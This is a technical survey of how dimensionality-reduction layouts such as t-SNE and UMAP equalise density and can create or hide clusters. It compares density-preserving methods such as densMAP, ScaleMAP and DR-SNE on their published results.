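In d dimensions, a Gaussian of width σ effectively covers a volume of about (4.13σ)^d, and the search widens the Gaussian until the number of vectors in that volume equals the perplexity. The proof assumes that the density is bounded above and below, and that the perplexity grows faster than log n but slower than n, where n is the number of vectors. A fixed perplexity of 30 does not meet the second condition, so the formula is only a rough guide in that case.

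In the layout, t-SNE uses the same Student-t kernel around every dot, so it does not restore the widths. Van der Maaten and Hinton had already noticed that, for the same reason, leaving every point of a two-dimensional dataset where it is does not give a perfect layout in SNE, t-SNE's predecessor.

Density doesn't have to change abruptly for this to happen. Murray and Pickarski also worked out the attraction in the limit of very many vectors, for a version of t-SNE with stronger attraction. (In ordinary t-SNE, attraction fades as n grows, and they showed that the layout never settles to a limit.) Up to a constant, it is

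$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\sigma_i\, s_i)^2$$

where sᵢ measures how much the layout stretches the surroundings of vector i. The product σᵢsᵢ is the size of the vector's neighbourhood on the map. A neighbourhood that takes up a centimetre on the map therefore costs the same whether it was wide or narrow in the data, which favours drawing all neighbourhoods at similar sizes.

### UMAP's assumption of an even spread

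UMAP reaches the same result through an explicit assumption. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) assume that the data are spread evenly over a manifold, a possibly curved surface of some lower dimension. They acknowledge that real data rarely fit this assumption, so they change how distance is measured until it holds.

On an evenly covered surface, balls of equal volume contain about the same number of points, so a ball containing exactly a vector's k nearest neighbours should have the same volume everywhere. In a sparse region that ball looks larger, so UMAP measures distances there in larger units, as if a mile were longer in the countryside so that every village had its 15 nearest neighbours within one mile. Each vector has its own unit, so the distance between two vectors can depend on whose unit is used, and UMAP has to combine the two directions of each link.

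The program implements this with the local scale σᵢ. Doubling all distances doubles σᵢ and the nearest-neighbour offset ρᵢ, so the link weights stay the same.

The offset removes still more information about density. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 had weights 1.00, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14 get exactly the same weights, although the fourth neighbour is 3.5 times as far away. In ten intrinsic dimensions, that makes the estimated density about 276,000 times lower.

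UMAP's layout also uses one curve for all pairs of dots. McInnes and colleagues call the minimum distance, which shapes this curve, "an essentially aesthetic parameter", so how crowded the dots are inside a UMAP cluster depends partly on the user's taste.

### Two clusters, one twice the size of the other

Suppose cluster A is 5,000 vectors that fill a ball in ten dimensions, and cluster B is a distant copy of A at twice the scale. B has the same number of vectors in 2¹⁰ times the volume, so A is 1,024 times as dense as B.

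Every distance within B is twice the corresponding distance within A, so t-SNE doubles the widths in B and gets the same affinities. If the affinities between the clusters are zero, the full affinity table is two identical blocks with zeros elsewhere. Swapping each dot of A with its counterpart in B then leaves the loss of any layout unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour a larger area for B, and the two clusters should come out at about the same size.

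| | Radius of B relative to A | Density of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| The data, in ten dimensions | 2 | 1,024 |
| A layout that keeps the ratio of radii | 2 | 4 |
| A layout that keeps the ratio of densities | 32 | 1,024 |
| A t-SNE layout | about 1 | about 1 |

The argument needs the affinity between the clusters to be negligible. The looser cluster, B, breaks this condition first because its curves are twice as wide. A gap of 20 widths in A is only 10 widths in B, though even at that distance the curve has fallen to about 10⁻²² of its height. The perplexity must also be well below the size of each cluster. A cluster of 50 vectors can't provide 100 effective neighbours, so the curves would have to widen until they reached the other cluster. The argument holds for UMAP if no vector has any of its k nearest neighbours in the other cluster, because the weights between the clusters are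 then exactly zero.

The starting positions can matter too. PCA places B over a wider area than A, and a run that stops early may keep some of that difference.

Two clusters also need equal numbers of dots to get equal areas on the map. At a fixed perplexity, every dot has about the same number of effective neighbours, which take up a similar amount of room, so a cluster with more dots needs more area. According to *Index t-SNE* (2021), the diameter of a two-dimensional t-SNE layout grows as the square root of the number of points, so its area grows in proportion to that number. If B had 10,000 vectors instead of 5,000, it would probably take up about twice the area of A, whatever its volume in the data.

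### What no layout can avoid

The density ratio shrinks from 1,024 to 1 for two reasons. Moving to two dimensions reduces it by a factor of 256, to 4, even if the layout keeps the radii, because doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only 4. Equalising the local scales removes the remaining factor of 4.

Only the second loss comes from the choice of objective. A different objective could favour layouts that draw B wider than A, as some methods do. But no objective can make area grow with width as fast as ten-dimensional volume does. B is twice as wide as A in the data, but a layout would have to draw it 32 times as wide to show the true density ratio. If B were 20 centimetres across, A would be about 6 millimetres.

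For this reason, *DR-SNE* (Kazanskii, 2026) distinguishes density from what it calls relative local concentration, which is based on the inverse of a vector's mean distance to its nearest neighbours. For A and B the ratio of concentrations is 2 to 1, which a flat map can show without exaggeration. But this is a ratio of lengths, so a reader who takes it for a ratio of densities will be wrong by a factor of 512.

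The growth of volume also causes trouble inside a single cluster. If vectors fill a ball in ten dimensions evenly, only 1 in 1,024 lies within half the radius, compared with a quarter in an evenly filled disc. Half of the vectors lie in the outermost 7% of the radius. A two-dimensional layout that kept each vector's distance from the centre would have only 1/256 as many dots per unit of area at half the radius as at the rim, so the evenly filled ball would look like a ring.

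A layout that keeps small distances accurate runs out of room for the vectors at moderate distances, which van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem. t-SNE's heavy-tailed kernel reduces the crowding but doesn't restore the original volumes.

### Cluster sizes in experiments

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) gives the best-known demonstrations, using small artificial datasets. One dataset had two Gaussian clusters in a plane, one 10 times as dispersed as the other, but they looked about the same size in the t-SNE layouts. The data had only two dimensions, so the loss of dimensions can't explain this, which leaves the equalised widths as the cause.

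Another dataset had two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with one 50 times as tight as the other. The density ratio is around 10⁸⁵ to 1, which no picture could show. At perplexity 30 the layout correctly placed the tight group inside the loose one but drew it far too large. At perplexity 50 the loose group became a ring. The two-cluster argument doesn't apply here because the groups are not separate. A loose point is about 7 of the loose group's standard deviations from every tight point but about 10 from the other loose points, so its nearest neighbours are all in the tight group.

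Equalisation can change shapes as well as sizes. When Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to map two parallel lines of 75 points each, the lines bent slightly outwards because t-SNE enlarged the middle of each line, which is more crowded than the ends. With three equal clusters of 50 points and a perplexity of 100, one cluster wrongly appeared much smaller than the others. Perplexity should be lower than the number of points in each cluster.

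They also drew 500 points from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 30, t-SNE laid them out as an almost even cloud, without the dense centre a reader might expect. This reflects the data better than any linear projection could, because nearly all such points lie about 10 standard deviations from the mean and none lie close to it. PCA would show a crowded centre made of points that differ in the 98 dimensions it had dropped. Reading density from PCA is therefore no safer than reading it from t-SNE.

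The effect also occurs in real data and with methods other than t-SNE. Kazanskii tested three groups with the same number of points but different scales. t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP kept the groups apart but substantially changed their relative sizes. Narayan and colleagues compared neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, from the tumours and blood of lung cancer patients. The two sets were about equally varied, but the 2,861 cells from tumours took up much less of the t-SNE map than the 9,217 from blood.

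A map can even make sparse regions of the data look denser than dense ones. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting t-SNE layouts, describes a case where the densest neighbourhoods in the data were spread out on the map, while some of the sparsest were the most compact. In part of one sparse cluster, most of the dots overlapped, which hid some of the variation inside it.

### What equalisation is good for

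Equalisation keeps sparse groups visible. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered using one width for all vectors and dividing by a single sum over all pairs. An outlier would then have almost no affinity with any other vector, so its position would hardly affect the loss. With a separate width for each vector, every vector has at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity.

In ten dimensions, the neighbours that count for a vector in A typically lie about 3.2 widths away, where the Gaussian has a height of e⁻⁵. If the same width applied in B, the corresponding neighbours would be 6.3 widths away, at a height of e⁻²⁰. Pairs in B would then have about three million times less affinity than pairs in A, and the layout would show almost none of B's internal structure. Using B's width for both clusters would blur the fine structure of A, because the Gaussian around each vector in A would reach far more of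 the cluster's 5,000 vectors than the perplexity specifies.

Equalising density seems a reasonable default for surveying a large collection. It gives a loose group of vectors on an unusual subject about as much room per member as a tight group of near-identical ones, so readers can look inside both.

Equalising density does not make groups with few members easier to see. In the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic data, 94% of participants describe themselves as white. Narayan and colleagues found that this group took up most of the map in both t-SNE and UMAP, while the clusters of Asian and Black participants were barely visible. The choice of inputs can therefore change a map as much as any part of the layout algorithm.

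### Reading area, crowding and empty space

If one cluster on a map is much larger than another, it probably has more members, but the smaller cluster may well be more varied. Areas can be compared only within one layout, since a different perplexity or minimum distance would change the sizes.

A dark patch inside a cluster shows that dots are close together or overlap on the map, but the vectors behind them may not be close together. A map can preserve some information about density. Kazanskii measured rank correlations between densities on t-SNE maps and densities in the original data, and they ranged from about 0 to about 0.8, depending on the dataset. A reader can't tell from the map alone how well it preserves density.

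Empty space between two clusters suggests that few vectors on one side have close neighbours on the other. The width of the gap is much less informative. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 gave a fair impression of the distances, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a fair impression. A blank patch on the map also does not correspond to an empty region of the original space, because the algorithm assigns positions only to vectors.

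A map can use colour to show density computed from the original vectors, as *t-viSNE* does. The distance to the k-th neighbour is better to plot than the density itself, because in ten dimensions a 7% error in the distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about two.

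## Layout methods that try to preserve density

A layout algorithm can keep some information about density if its loss includes a density term. Narayan and colleagues published two such methods in 2021: den-SNE, which extends t-SNE, and densMAP, which extends UMAP. Both keep the original forces and add another that spreads out sparse regions and tightens dense ones.

### The local radius

Both methods measure density through the local radius, an average squared distance from a vector to its neighbours:

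$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j p_{ij}}$$

The weights pᵢⱼ are the affinities that t-SNE already computes, and densMAP uses UMAP's link weights instead. A large local radius means the region is sparse.

The local radius recovers information that the weights leave out. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 got the same UMAP weights as neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14. The weighted average of the squared distances is 4.2 for the first set and 140 for the second, which correspond to distances of about 2.1 and 11.8.

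In the layout, the methods take the same kind of average over dots, weighted by the layout similarities qᵢⱼ. Weights that adapt to each dot would match the data more closely, but the optimiser needs a gradient, and the search for those weights has no usable one.

### A correlation added to the loss

Narayan and colleagues aim for a power law between the radius in the data and the radius in the layout. Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

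$$R_i^{\text{layout}} \approx \alpha\,(R_i^{\text{data}})^{\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log R_i^{\text{layout}} \approx \beta \log R_i^{\text{data}} + \log\alpha$$

The methods don't need to know α or β, because points on any rising line have a correlation of 1. They simply reward a high correlation. Poorna and Cicerone (2026), in *ScaleMAP*, write densMAP's loss as

$$L = L_{\text{UMAP}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{corr}\big(\log R^{\text{data}},\, \log R^{\text{layout}}\big)$$

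The weight λ sets how much the correlation counts relative to UMAP's own loss. The program first runs ordinary UMAP and adds the density term only near the end. R-universe's *Package 'densvis'*, the manual for an R version of these methods, lists defaults of 0.1 for the weight and the last 30% of the 750 rounds for the density term. The delay makes sense because a dot may be far from its neighbours early in the run, and its local radius would then reflect the unfinished layout.

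### What a perfect correlation leaves open

A layout can have a high correlation and still show the wrong ratios. In the earlier example, cluster B is twice as wide as cluster A in ten dimensions. If all vectors within a cluster have the same local radius, the plot of log radii has only two distinct points, and two points always lie on a line. The correlation is therefore perfect whether the layout draws B 1.01, 2 or 50 times as wide as A.

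Kazanskii makes the same point for any number of radii. The layout exaggerates differences in scale when β is above 1 and compresses them when β is below 1, but the correlation is 1 either way. Showing the true density ratio, with B drawn 32 times as wide as A, would require β = 5, half the intrinsic dimension. The density term has the same value at β = 5 as at β = 0.1. UMAP's own forces push clusters towards similar sizes, so β will probably end up well below 5.

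A densMAP map should rank regions by density roughly correctly, but how much denser one region is than another has to be measured from the original vectors.

### Experiments with den-SNE and densMAP

Narayan and colleagues first used simulated Gaussian clouds of different widths. t-SNE and UMAP drew the clouds at about the same size, while den-SNE and densMAP showed the differences. In another simulation, the width stayed constant but one region had extra points. t-SNE and UMAP enlarged that region, which made it look more varied than it was. *EmbedOR* (2025), which presents a different layout method, includes a similar test with three Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Of t-SNE, UMAP, densMAP and EmbedOR, only densMAP preserved the difference in width.

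For real data, Narayan and colleagues calculated R², the squared correlation between log local radii in the data and in the layout.

| Dataset | t-SNE | den-SNE | UMAP | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,861 immune cells from lung cancer patients | 0.004 | 0.650 | 0.045 | 0.590 |
| 68,551 blood cells | 0.052 | 0.704 | 0.000 | 0.712 |
| Cells from roundworm embryos | 0.000 | 0.619 | 0.045 | 0.590 |

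The UMAP and densMAP figures are the same for the lung and roundworm data, which may be a copying error. None of the other t-SNE or UMAP settings tested on the lung data raised R² above 0.05.

These scores use the quantity that the methods optimise, so high values are not surprising. Narayan and colleagues therefore also counted the dots within a fixed distance of each dot, a count that is not part of the loss. With these counts, R² was between 0.585 and 0.727 for the new methods and at most 0.063 for the old ones.

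The densMAP layout of the blood cells also suggested a new difference between two kinds of monocyte, a type of white blood cell. The less specialised kind formed a sparse cluster next to a dense cluster of the more specialised kind. Narayan and colleagues tested this difference by measuring local radii in the original gene-expression data of two other studies, and the less specialised monocytes were sparser there too.

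Ordinary maps of MNIST show ten clusters of similar size, but den-SNE and densMAP draw the cluster of 1s much smaller than the others, and the 1s do vary least in the original images. In the UK Biobank maps, preserving density enlarged the clusters of Asian and Black participants and shrank the cluster of white participants.

### Scattered points

Narayan and colleagues found that their methods mostly did as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP in tests of clustering and pairwise distances. Poorna and Cicerone got a much less favourable result when they tested nearest neighbours. On 264,824 immune cells, recall of the 15 nearest neighbours fell from 0.12 with UMAP to 0.05 with densMAP. The share of disconnected points, meaning points whose 100 nearest neighbours on the map include none of their 100 nearest neighbours in the data, rose from 0.8% to 6.4%.

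They attribute this to how densMAP applies its density term. The term changes only the attractive moves, where it can work against attraction, while repulsion stays at full strength. Some dots leave their neighbourhood and may never return, because UMAP's attraction fades with distance. On a map of features, such a dot would look like an unusual feature even if there were dozens of very similar features elsewhere on the map.

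Poorna and Cicerone's own method, ScaleMAP, adds no term to the loss. It divides the distance between two dots by the local radii of the original vectors before UMAP computes its forces:

$$\tilde d_{ij}^{\,2} = \frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}{r_i\,r_j}$$

Here r is the square root of R, so it is a length. If r is the same throughout a cluster, UMAP's loss depends only on each distance between dots divided by r. A cluster with twice the r should therefore be twice as wide. This sets the exponent β to about 1, whereas densMAP does not fix it. Attraction and repulsion both use the new distance, so the balance between them stays the same.

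| Dataset | Recall: UMAP | densMAP | ScaleMAP | Density R²: UMAP | densMAP | ScaleMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Scan of a mammoth skeleton | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Immune cells | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Bone-marrow cells | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

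ScaleMAP mostly avoids losing neighbours, although it disconnects slightly more points than UMAP on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It takes about twice as long as UMAP, roughly the same as densMAP in the same tests. Narayan and colleagues reported an overhead of only about 20% for densMAP, but densMAP also runs twice as many rounds as UMAP by default. On the immune cells, ScaleMAP showed thin bridges between cell types that were not visible in UMAP's layout. Poorna and Cicerone checked two of these bridges by linking each cell on them to its two nearest neighbours in the original data.

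Preserving density can make a large group hard to see. In the bone-marrow data, a large share of the cells give no signal on any of the eight measured markers, so their vectors are nearly identical. ScaleMAP draws these cells as a speck that becomes visible only at 300 times magnification, and at normal size the map looks almost empty. UMAP spreads the same cells over a large area. For someone surveying an unfamiliar collection, shrinking one of its largest groups to a speck may be worse than showing the wrong densities.

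ScaleMAP cannot show true density ratios, because an exponent of 1 preserves only the ratio of radii. When Poorna and Cicerone doubled the strength of the rescaling on a synthetic dataset, the layout broke apart.

### DR-SNE

Kazanskii's method, DR-SNE, fixes the exponent through the loss. For each vector it computes the inverse of the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, then divides by the average over all vectors:

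$$c_i = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)} \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde c_i = \frac{c_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_l c_l}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero when vectors coincide. Dividing by the average removes the overall scale, since the units of a layout are arbitrary. DR-SNE does the same with the dots and adds the mean squared difference of the logarithms to t-SNE's loss:

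$$L = L_{\text{t-SNE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\log \tilde c_i^{\,\text{data}} - \log \tilde c_i^{\,\text{layout}}\big)^2$$

The added term is zero only if every ratio of neighbour distances is the same in the layout as in the data. If B were 1.01 times as wide as A in the layout, the correlation would be perfect, but the term would still add a penalty.

The quantity c is the relative local concentration described earlier, which becomes a density only when raised to the power of the intrinsic dimension. An early version of the preprint called it density. The early version also claimed that t-SNE's similarities, in the data and in the layout alike, give every point a total of exactly 1/n. With t-SNE's symmetric affinities, the total in the data is

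$$\sum_j p_{ij} = \frac{1}{2n}\Big(1+\sum_j p_{i|j}\Big)$$

An outlier that is no other vector's neighbour gets about 1/(2n), and a vector that is a close neighbour of many others gets more than 1/n. In the layout, only the sum over all pairs is fixed. The claim no longer appears in the current version, and DR-SNE doesn't depend on it.

The weight λ trades neighbours for concentration. Kazanskii varied it on 3,000 blood cells.

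| Weight λ | Concentration correlation | Trustworthiness | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.910 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.925 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.900 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.805 | 0.03 |

A small weight raised all three scores. With larger weights the correlation approached 1, but the clusters dissolved. DR-SNE is also slow, because it compares every pair of points in every round. The runs on 3,000 cells took about 21 seconds each. If the time grows with the square of the number of points, the 485,859 Wikipedia paragraphs would take about six days.

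### Scores that repeat the objective

Kazanskii compared six methods on seven datasets. On MNIST, the correlation between log concentrations in the data and in the layout was 0.039 for UMAP, 0.118 for t-SNE, 0.908 for den-SNE, 0.987 for densMAP and 0.991 for DR-SNE. DR-SNE had the highest correlation on every dataset.

This result is weak evidence about which method is best, because the score measures almost exactly what DR-SNE optimises. Kazanskii also chose each method's settings to maximise that score, subject to a minimum trustworthiness. He now calls it "an objective-aligned self-test" and adds an independent check, the rank correlation between densities estimated from the distance to the 30th neighbour.

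By that check, den-SNE was best on four datasets and densMAP on two. DR-SNE did worse than plain t-SNE on a set of small digit images (0.46 against 0.80) and on points along a helix (0.24 against 0.53). Kazanskii takes the disagreement as evidence that concentration and density are different properties. They do differ by an exponent, but that can't explain the disagreement, because raising every inverse distance to the tenth power leaves the ranks, and so the rank correlation, unchanged. The size of the neighbourhood is a likelier cause. DR-SNE fitted concentration over 300 neighbours, 6% of a set of 5,000 points, and a layout can preserve broad contrasts but lose those among 30 neighbours.

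On MNIST, the independent check gave values between −0.011 and 0.007 for all six methods. Other papers found quite different results. *DMT-Dens* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also used a rank correlation, based on the mean distance to the nearest neighbours.

| Measure on MNIST | t-SNE | UMAP | den-SNE | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii, log concentration | 0.118 | 0.039 | 0.908 | 0.987 |
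| Kazanskii, rank of density | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.011 |
| Wang and colleagues, rank of mean neighbour distance | 0.296 | −0.081 | 0.768 | 0.756 |
| Poorna and Cicerone, R² of log local radius | – | 0.00 | – | 0.60 |

An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, close to Wang and colleagues' figure for densMAP. Kazanskii's near-zero values look more like a calculation error than a property of the maps. Anyone who reports a "density correlation" evidently needs to define it, including the number of neighbours and whether the correlation uses ranks.

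The definition also implicitly assumes that the intrinsic dimension, d, is the same everywhere. If it is, log density is a constant minus d times log radius, and correlating radii amounts to correlating densities. But doubling the radius divides the density by 32 where the data vary in 5 directions, and by about a million where they vary in 20. In a collection that mixes such regions, a layout can preserve the radii perfectly and still rank the densities wrongly.

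A useless map can also have a high density correlation. In DMT-Dens, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to compute the positions, with a loss that rewards correlation between log distances to the 6th and 12th neighbours. The method normally focuses on the pairs that the layout gets most wrong. When they averaged over all pairs instead, density correlation on a large set of human cells rose from 0.86 to 0.96, but the share of nearest neighbours kept fell from 0.09 to 0.03.

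### Text and language-model vectors

There seems to be no published test of density-preserving layouts on activations, sparse-autoencoder features or language-model embeddings. Most of the evidence comes from cells and small images. Wang and colleagues came closest with the text dataset NG20, one of nine datasets they used. On NG20, the density correlation was 0.28 for UMAP, 0.39 for t-SNE, 0.67 for DMT-Dens, 0.76 for den-SNE and 0.80 for densMAP. A linear classifier given only the layout positions also predicted the text labels slightly better from den-SNE and densMAP than from the methods they extend, though its accuracy never reached 0.3.

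The result is encouraging, but preserving density may be harder with language-model vectors. In ten intrinsic dimensions, a tenfold difference in density changes the local radius by only 26%, and in twenty dimensions by 12%. Readers would hardly see the difference even in a layout that reproduced those radii exactly. Exact duplicates are also a problem because the distances between them are 0. The logarithms then depend on whatever small constant the program adds, and a few hundred duplicated paragraphs could dominate the correlation.

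Wang and colleagues warn that a preserved density is the density of the processed sample, which depends on how researchers collected and prepared the data. For cells, this means it can't be used to measure how common a cell type is in the body. A dense region of Wikipedia paragraphs may likewise reflect a template that editors reused thousands of times, or how someone split articles into paragraphs.

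### Showing density by colour

The alternative is to keep an ordinary layout and colour each dot by its local radius or its distance to the k-th neighbour in the original space, preferably on a logarithmic scale. Poorna and Cicerone coloured their bone-marrow maps this way, and the colours on the UMAP map show information about scale that the positions no longer do.

Colouring the dots takes almost no extra computation, since the neighbour graph already contains the distances. It doesn't move the dots, so the map keeps the neighbour recall of the method that made it. Each dot's colour shows its measured value, with no compromise between competing forces. With a legend, readers can see that the neighbours in one cluster are 1.3 times as far away as in another, a difference that would be very hard to judge from the spacing of dots.

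Colour has drawbacks too. It can no longer show clusters or labels, so a reader may need two copies of the map side by side. Where dots overlap, the map should show an average for each small area instead of individual dots. Readers may also still assume that a large cluster is varied, because they notice area before colour.

Colour can also mark where a layout has distorted distances, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a package that does this. The package was tested on UMAP and densMAP layouts of the roundworm atlas, with up to 5,000 cells from each of ten cell types. It highlights neighbourhoods that a layout has broken up and measures how much densMAP reduces the distortion.

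For a first survey of language-model vectors, an ordinary layout with colour showing density seems the safer choice. densMAP preserves density better but scatters some dots, and a reader can't tell these from real outliers without going back to the data. ScaleMAP may avoid much of this problem, but so far the evidence comes from the paper that introduced it. A density-preserving layout is more useful as a second picture, for instance to look for sparse bridges between groups that UMAP has pulled apart.

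## False clusters, hidden outliers and the limits of two dimensions

Most readers look at a map for its clusters. Mathematicians have proved that if clusters in the data are sufficiently well separated, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters in the layout. But a layout can also show sharply separated clusters when the data barely have any.

### What the theorems guarantee

The best-known proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening rounds in which t-SNE multiplies all attraction by a constant. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that the dots of each well-separated cluster contract exponentially fast in this phase, down to a size that depends on how well separated the clusters were in the data. They gave only an informal argument that two clusters would not contract onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE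 Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters end up apart if they are roughly spherical and far enough from one another in the data. For two clusters with the same centre but different widths, they proved that t-SNE recovers part of the inner cluster but could guarantee nothing about the outer one.

These proofs don't quite describe t-SNE as people run it. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the proofs use an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, while programs typically use 12 however many points there are. The proofs also cover only the early exaggeration stage. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the layout changed considerably in later rounds, so a separation reached early might not last.

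Real data often fail Arora and colleagues' conditions too. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) describe 2021 experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander on real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet them. t-SNE failed to show the clusters, and changing the perplexity or the optimiser didn't help. Sometimes a layout with a lower loss showed the clusters less clearly, which Haridas and Murray also saw in their own examples.

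Li and Mossel give an extreme case of a low loss with a useless picture. Suppose all vectors are equally far apart, so that every pair has the same affinity. The layout matches these affinities exactly only if all pairs of dots are also equally far apart. With four or more dots in a plane, this is possible only if they all lie on the same spot, so the best layout is a single point. Li and Mossel also prove that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best layout packs nearly all the dots into a tiny disc, although this proof assumes one fixed width σ for all points. They suggest that t-SNE may produce some of its good maps because it stops at a local minimum.

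### Adding a constant to every squared distance

A clustered layout doesn't imply clustered data because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Lee and Verleysen described this property in 2011, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, derive most of their results on clusters from it. With a constant C added, the affinity of vector i for vector j becomes

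$$\frac{e^{-(\delta_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(\delta_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-\delta_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\delta_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor containing C cancels, so every width σᵢ gives the same affinities and perplexity as before, and the search ends at the same width. The loss depends on the data only through these affinities, so each layout has the same loss as before.

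Suppose a vector has two others at squared distances 1 and 4. With σ = 1, its affinities for them are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104 and does not change the affinities, but the farther vector goes from twice as far away as the nearer one to only about 1.015 times as far.

Vectors with these new distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each vector an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √50 for that vector and 0 for all the others. Any two vectors then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

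Adding a positive constant to every squared distance weakens clusters, as measured by the silhouette score. If every squared distance is 1 within two clusters and 4 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to about 0.015, yet exactly the same layouts are possible.

Bergam and colleagues prove this in general. For any dataset partitioned into clusters, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. The two datasets have the same stationary layouts, where the forces on every dot balance, at every perplexity. A layout with a perfect score of 1 can thus come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. Which stationary layout a program reaches still depends on where the dots start.

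### An impostor dataset

Bergam and colleagues built such a weakened copy of a real dataset, measurements of 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. They shrank the squared distances until all were tiny, added 1 to each, and used a form of multidimensional scaling to find vectors with the resulting distances. Every cell in this impostor dataset is almost equally far from every other, but its t-SNE map is very hard to distinguish from the map of the real cells.

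The clusters on the impostor's map are present in the data, though very faint, so it would be too strong to call them false. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before.

Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be an advantage. Independent noise in each of a vector's 768 entries adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE ignores some of the noise. Bergam and colleagues mapped two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the maps hardly changed. Distance concentration makes MDS fail on the Wikipedia paragraphs, and t-SNE does better there partly because it ignores a constant. However, a reader can't tell from a t-SNE map whether the distances between two clusters are much larger than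 the distances within them or only one or two percent larger.

Many people first reduce their data with PCA, which breaks the exact invariance. Bergam and colleagues still produced a series of datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions.

The constant has some effect on UMAP, because UMAP uses distances instead of their squares. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 had UMAP weights of 1.00, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If 100 is added to each squared distance, the weights become 1.00, 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. Much larger constants have little further effect, because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour and rescales what remains. This fits the experiments, in which UMAP's maps of the real cells and the impostor showed much the same clusters, but in different positions.

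### Clusters from almost nothing

Bergam and colleagues also prove that nearly identical datasets can give completely different t-SNE maps. For any two layouts that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each layout, whose squared distances all agree to within 1% or any smaller margin. The proof starts with a dataset that produces each layout, then adds a constant to every squared distance in both datasets, large enough to make all the distances almost equal.

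They demonstrated this with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. By changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%, they produced very different t-SNE maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. They chose these changes deliberately, so random noise of the same size wouldn't necessarily produce clusters. But the experiment shows that very small differences in distance can determine what a map of high-dimensional vectors looks like.

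The optimiser can also create false clusters. Haridas and Murray consider data with perfect rotational symmetry, such as a single round cloud, which has no clusters. If the starting layout has a symmetry that matches one in the data, the forces preserve that symmetry as the dots settle into a stationary layout. Different symmetries lead to different layouts, some of which have false clusters or split regions that belong together. Haridas and Murray conclude that there are infinitely many such layouts, but the result depends on two unproved conjectures. One is that the dots don't keep drifting apart forever, and the other concerns whether each data point keeps a single position in the limit.

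The argument shows that the loss has many stationary layouts where a program could end up with spurious clusters, but not how often this happens. A stationary layout may be unstable, so that a small change moves the program away from it, and a real sample is never perfectly symmetric.

### One added point

Adding a single vector can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, but the PCA map hardly changed.

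In so many dimensions, two random points are about 63 apart if each entry has a variance of 1, but each is only about 45 from the mean. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the 400. At a perplexity of 30, about 55% of each point's affinity goes to it if the other distances are roughly equal. The width σ must then be larger to include enough other neighbours, which blurs the small difference between a point's own cluster and the other one.

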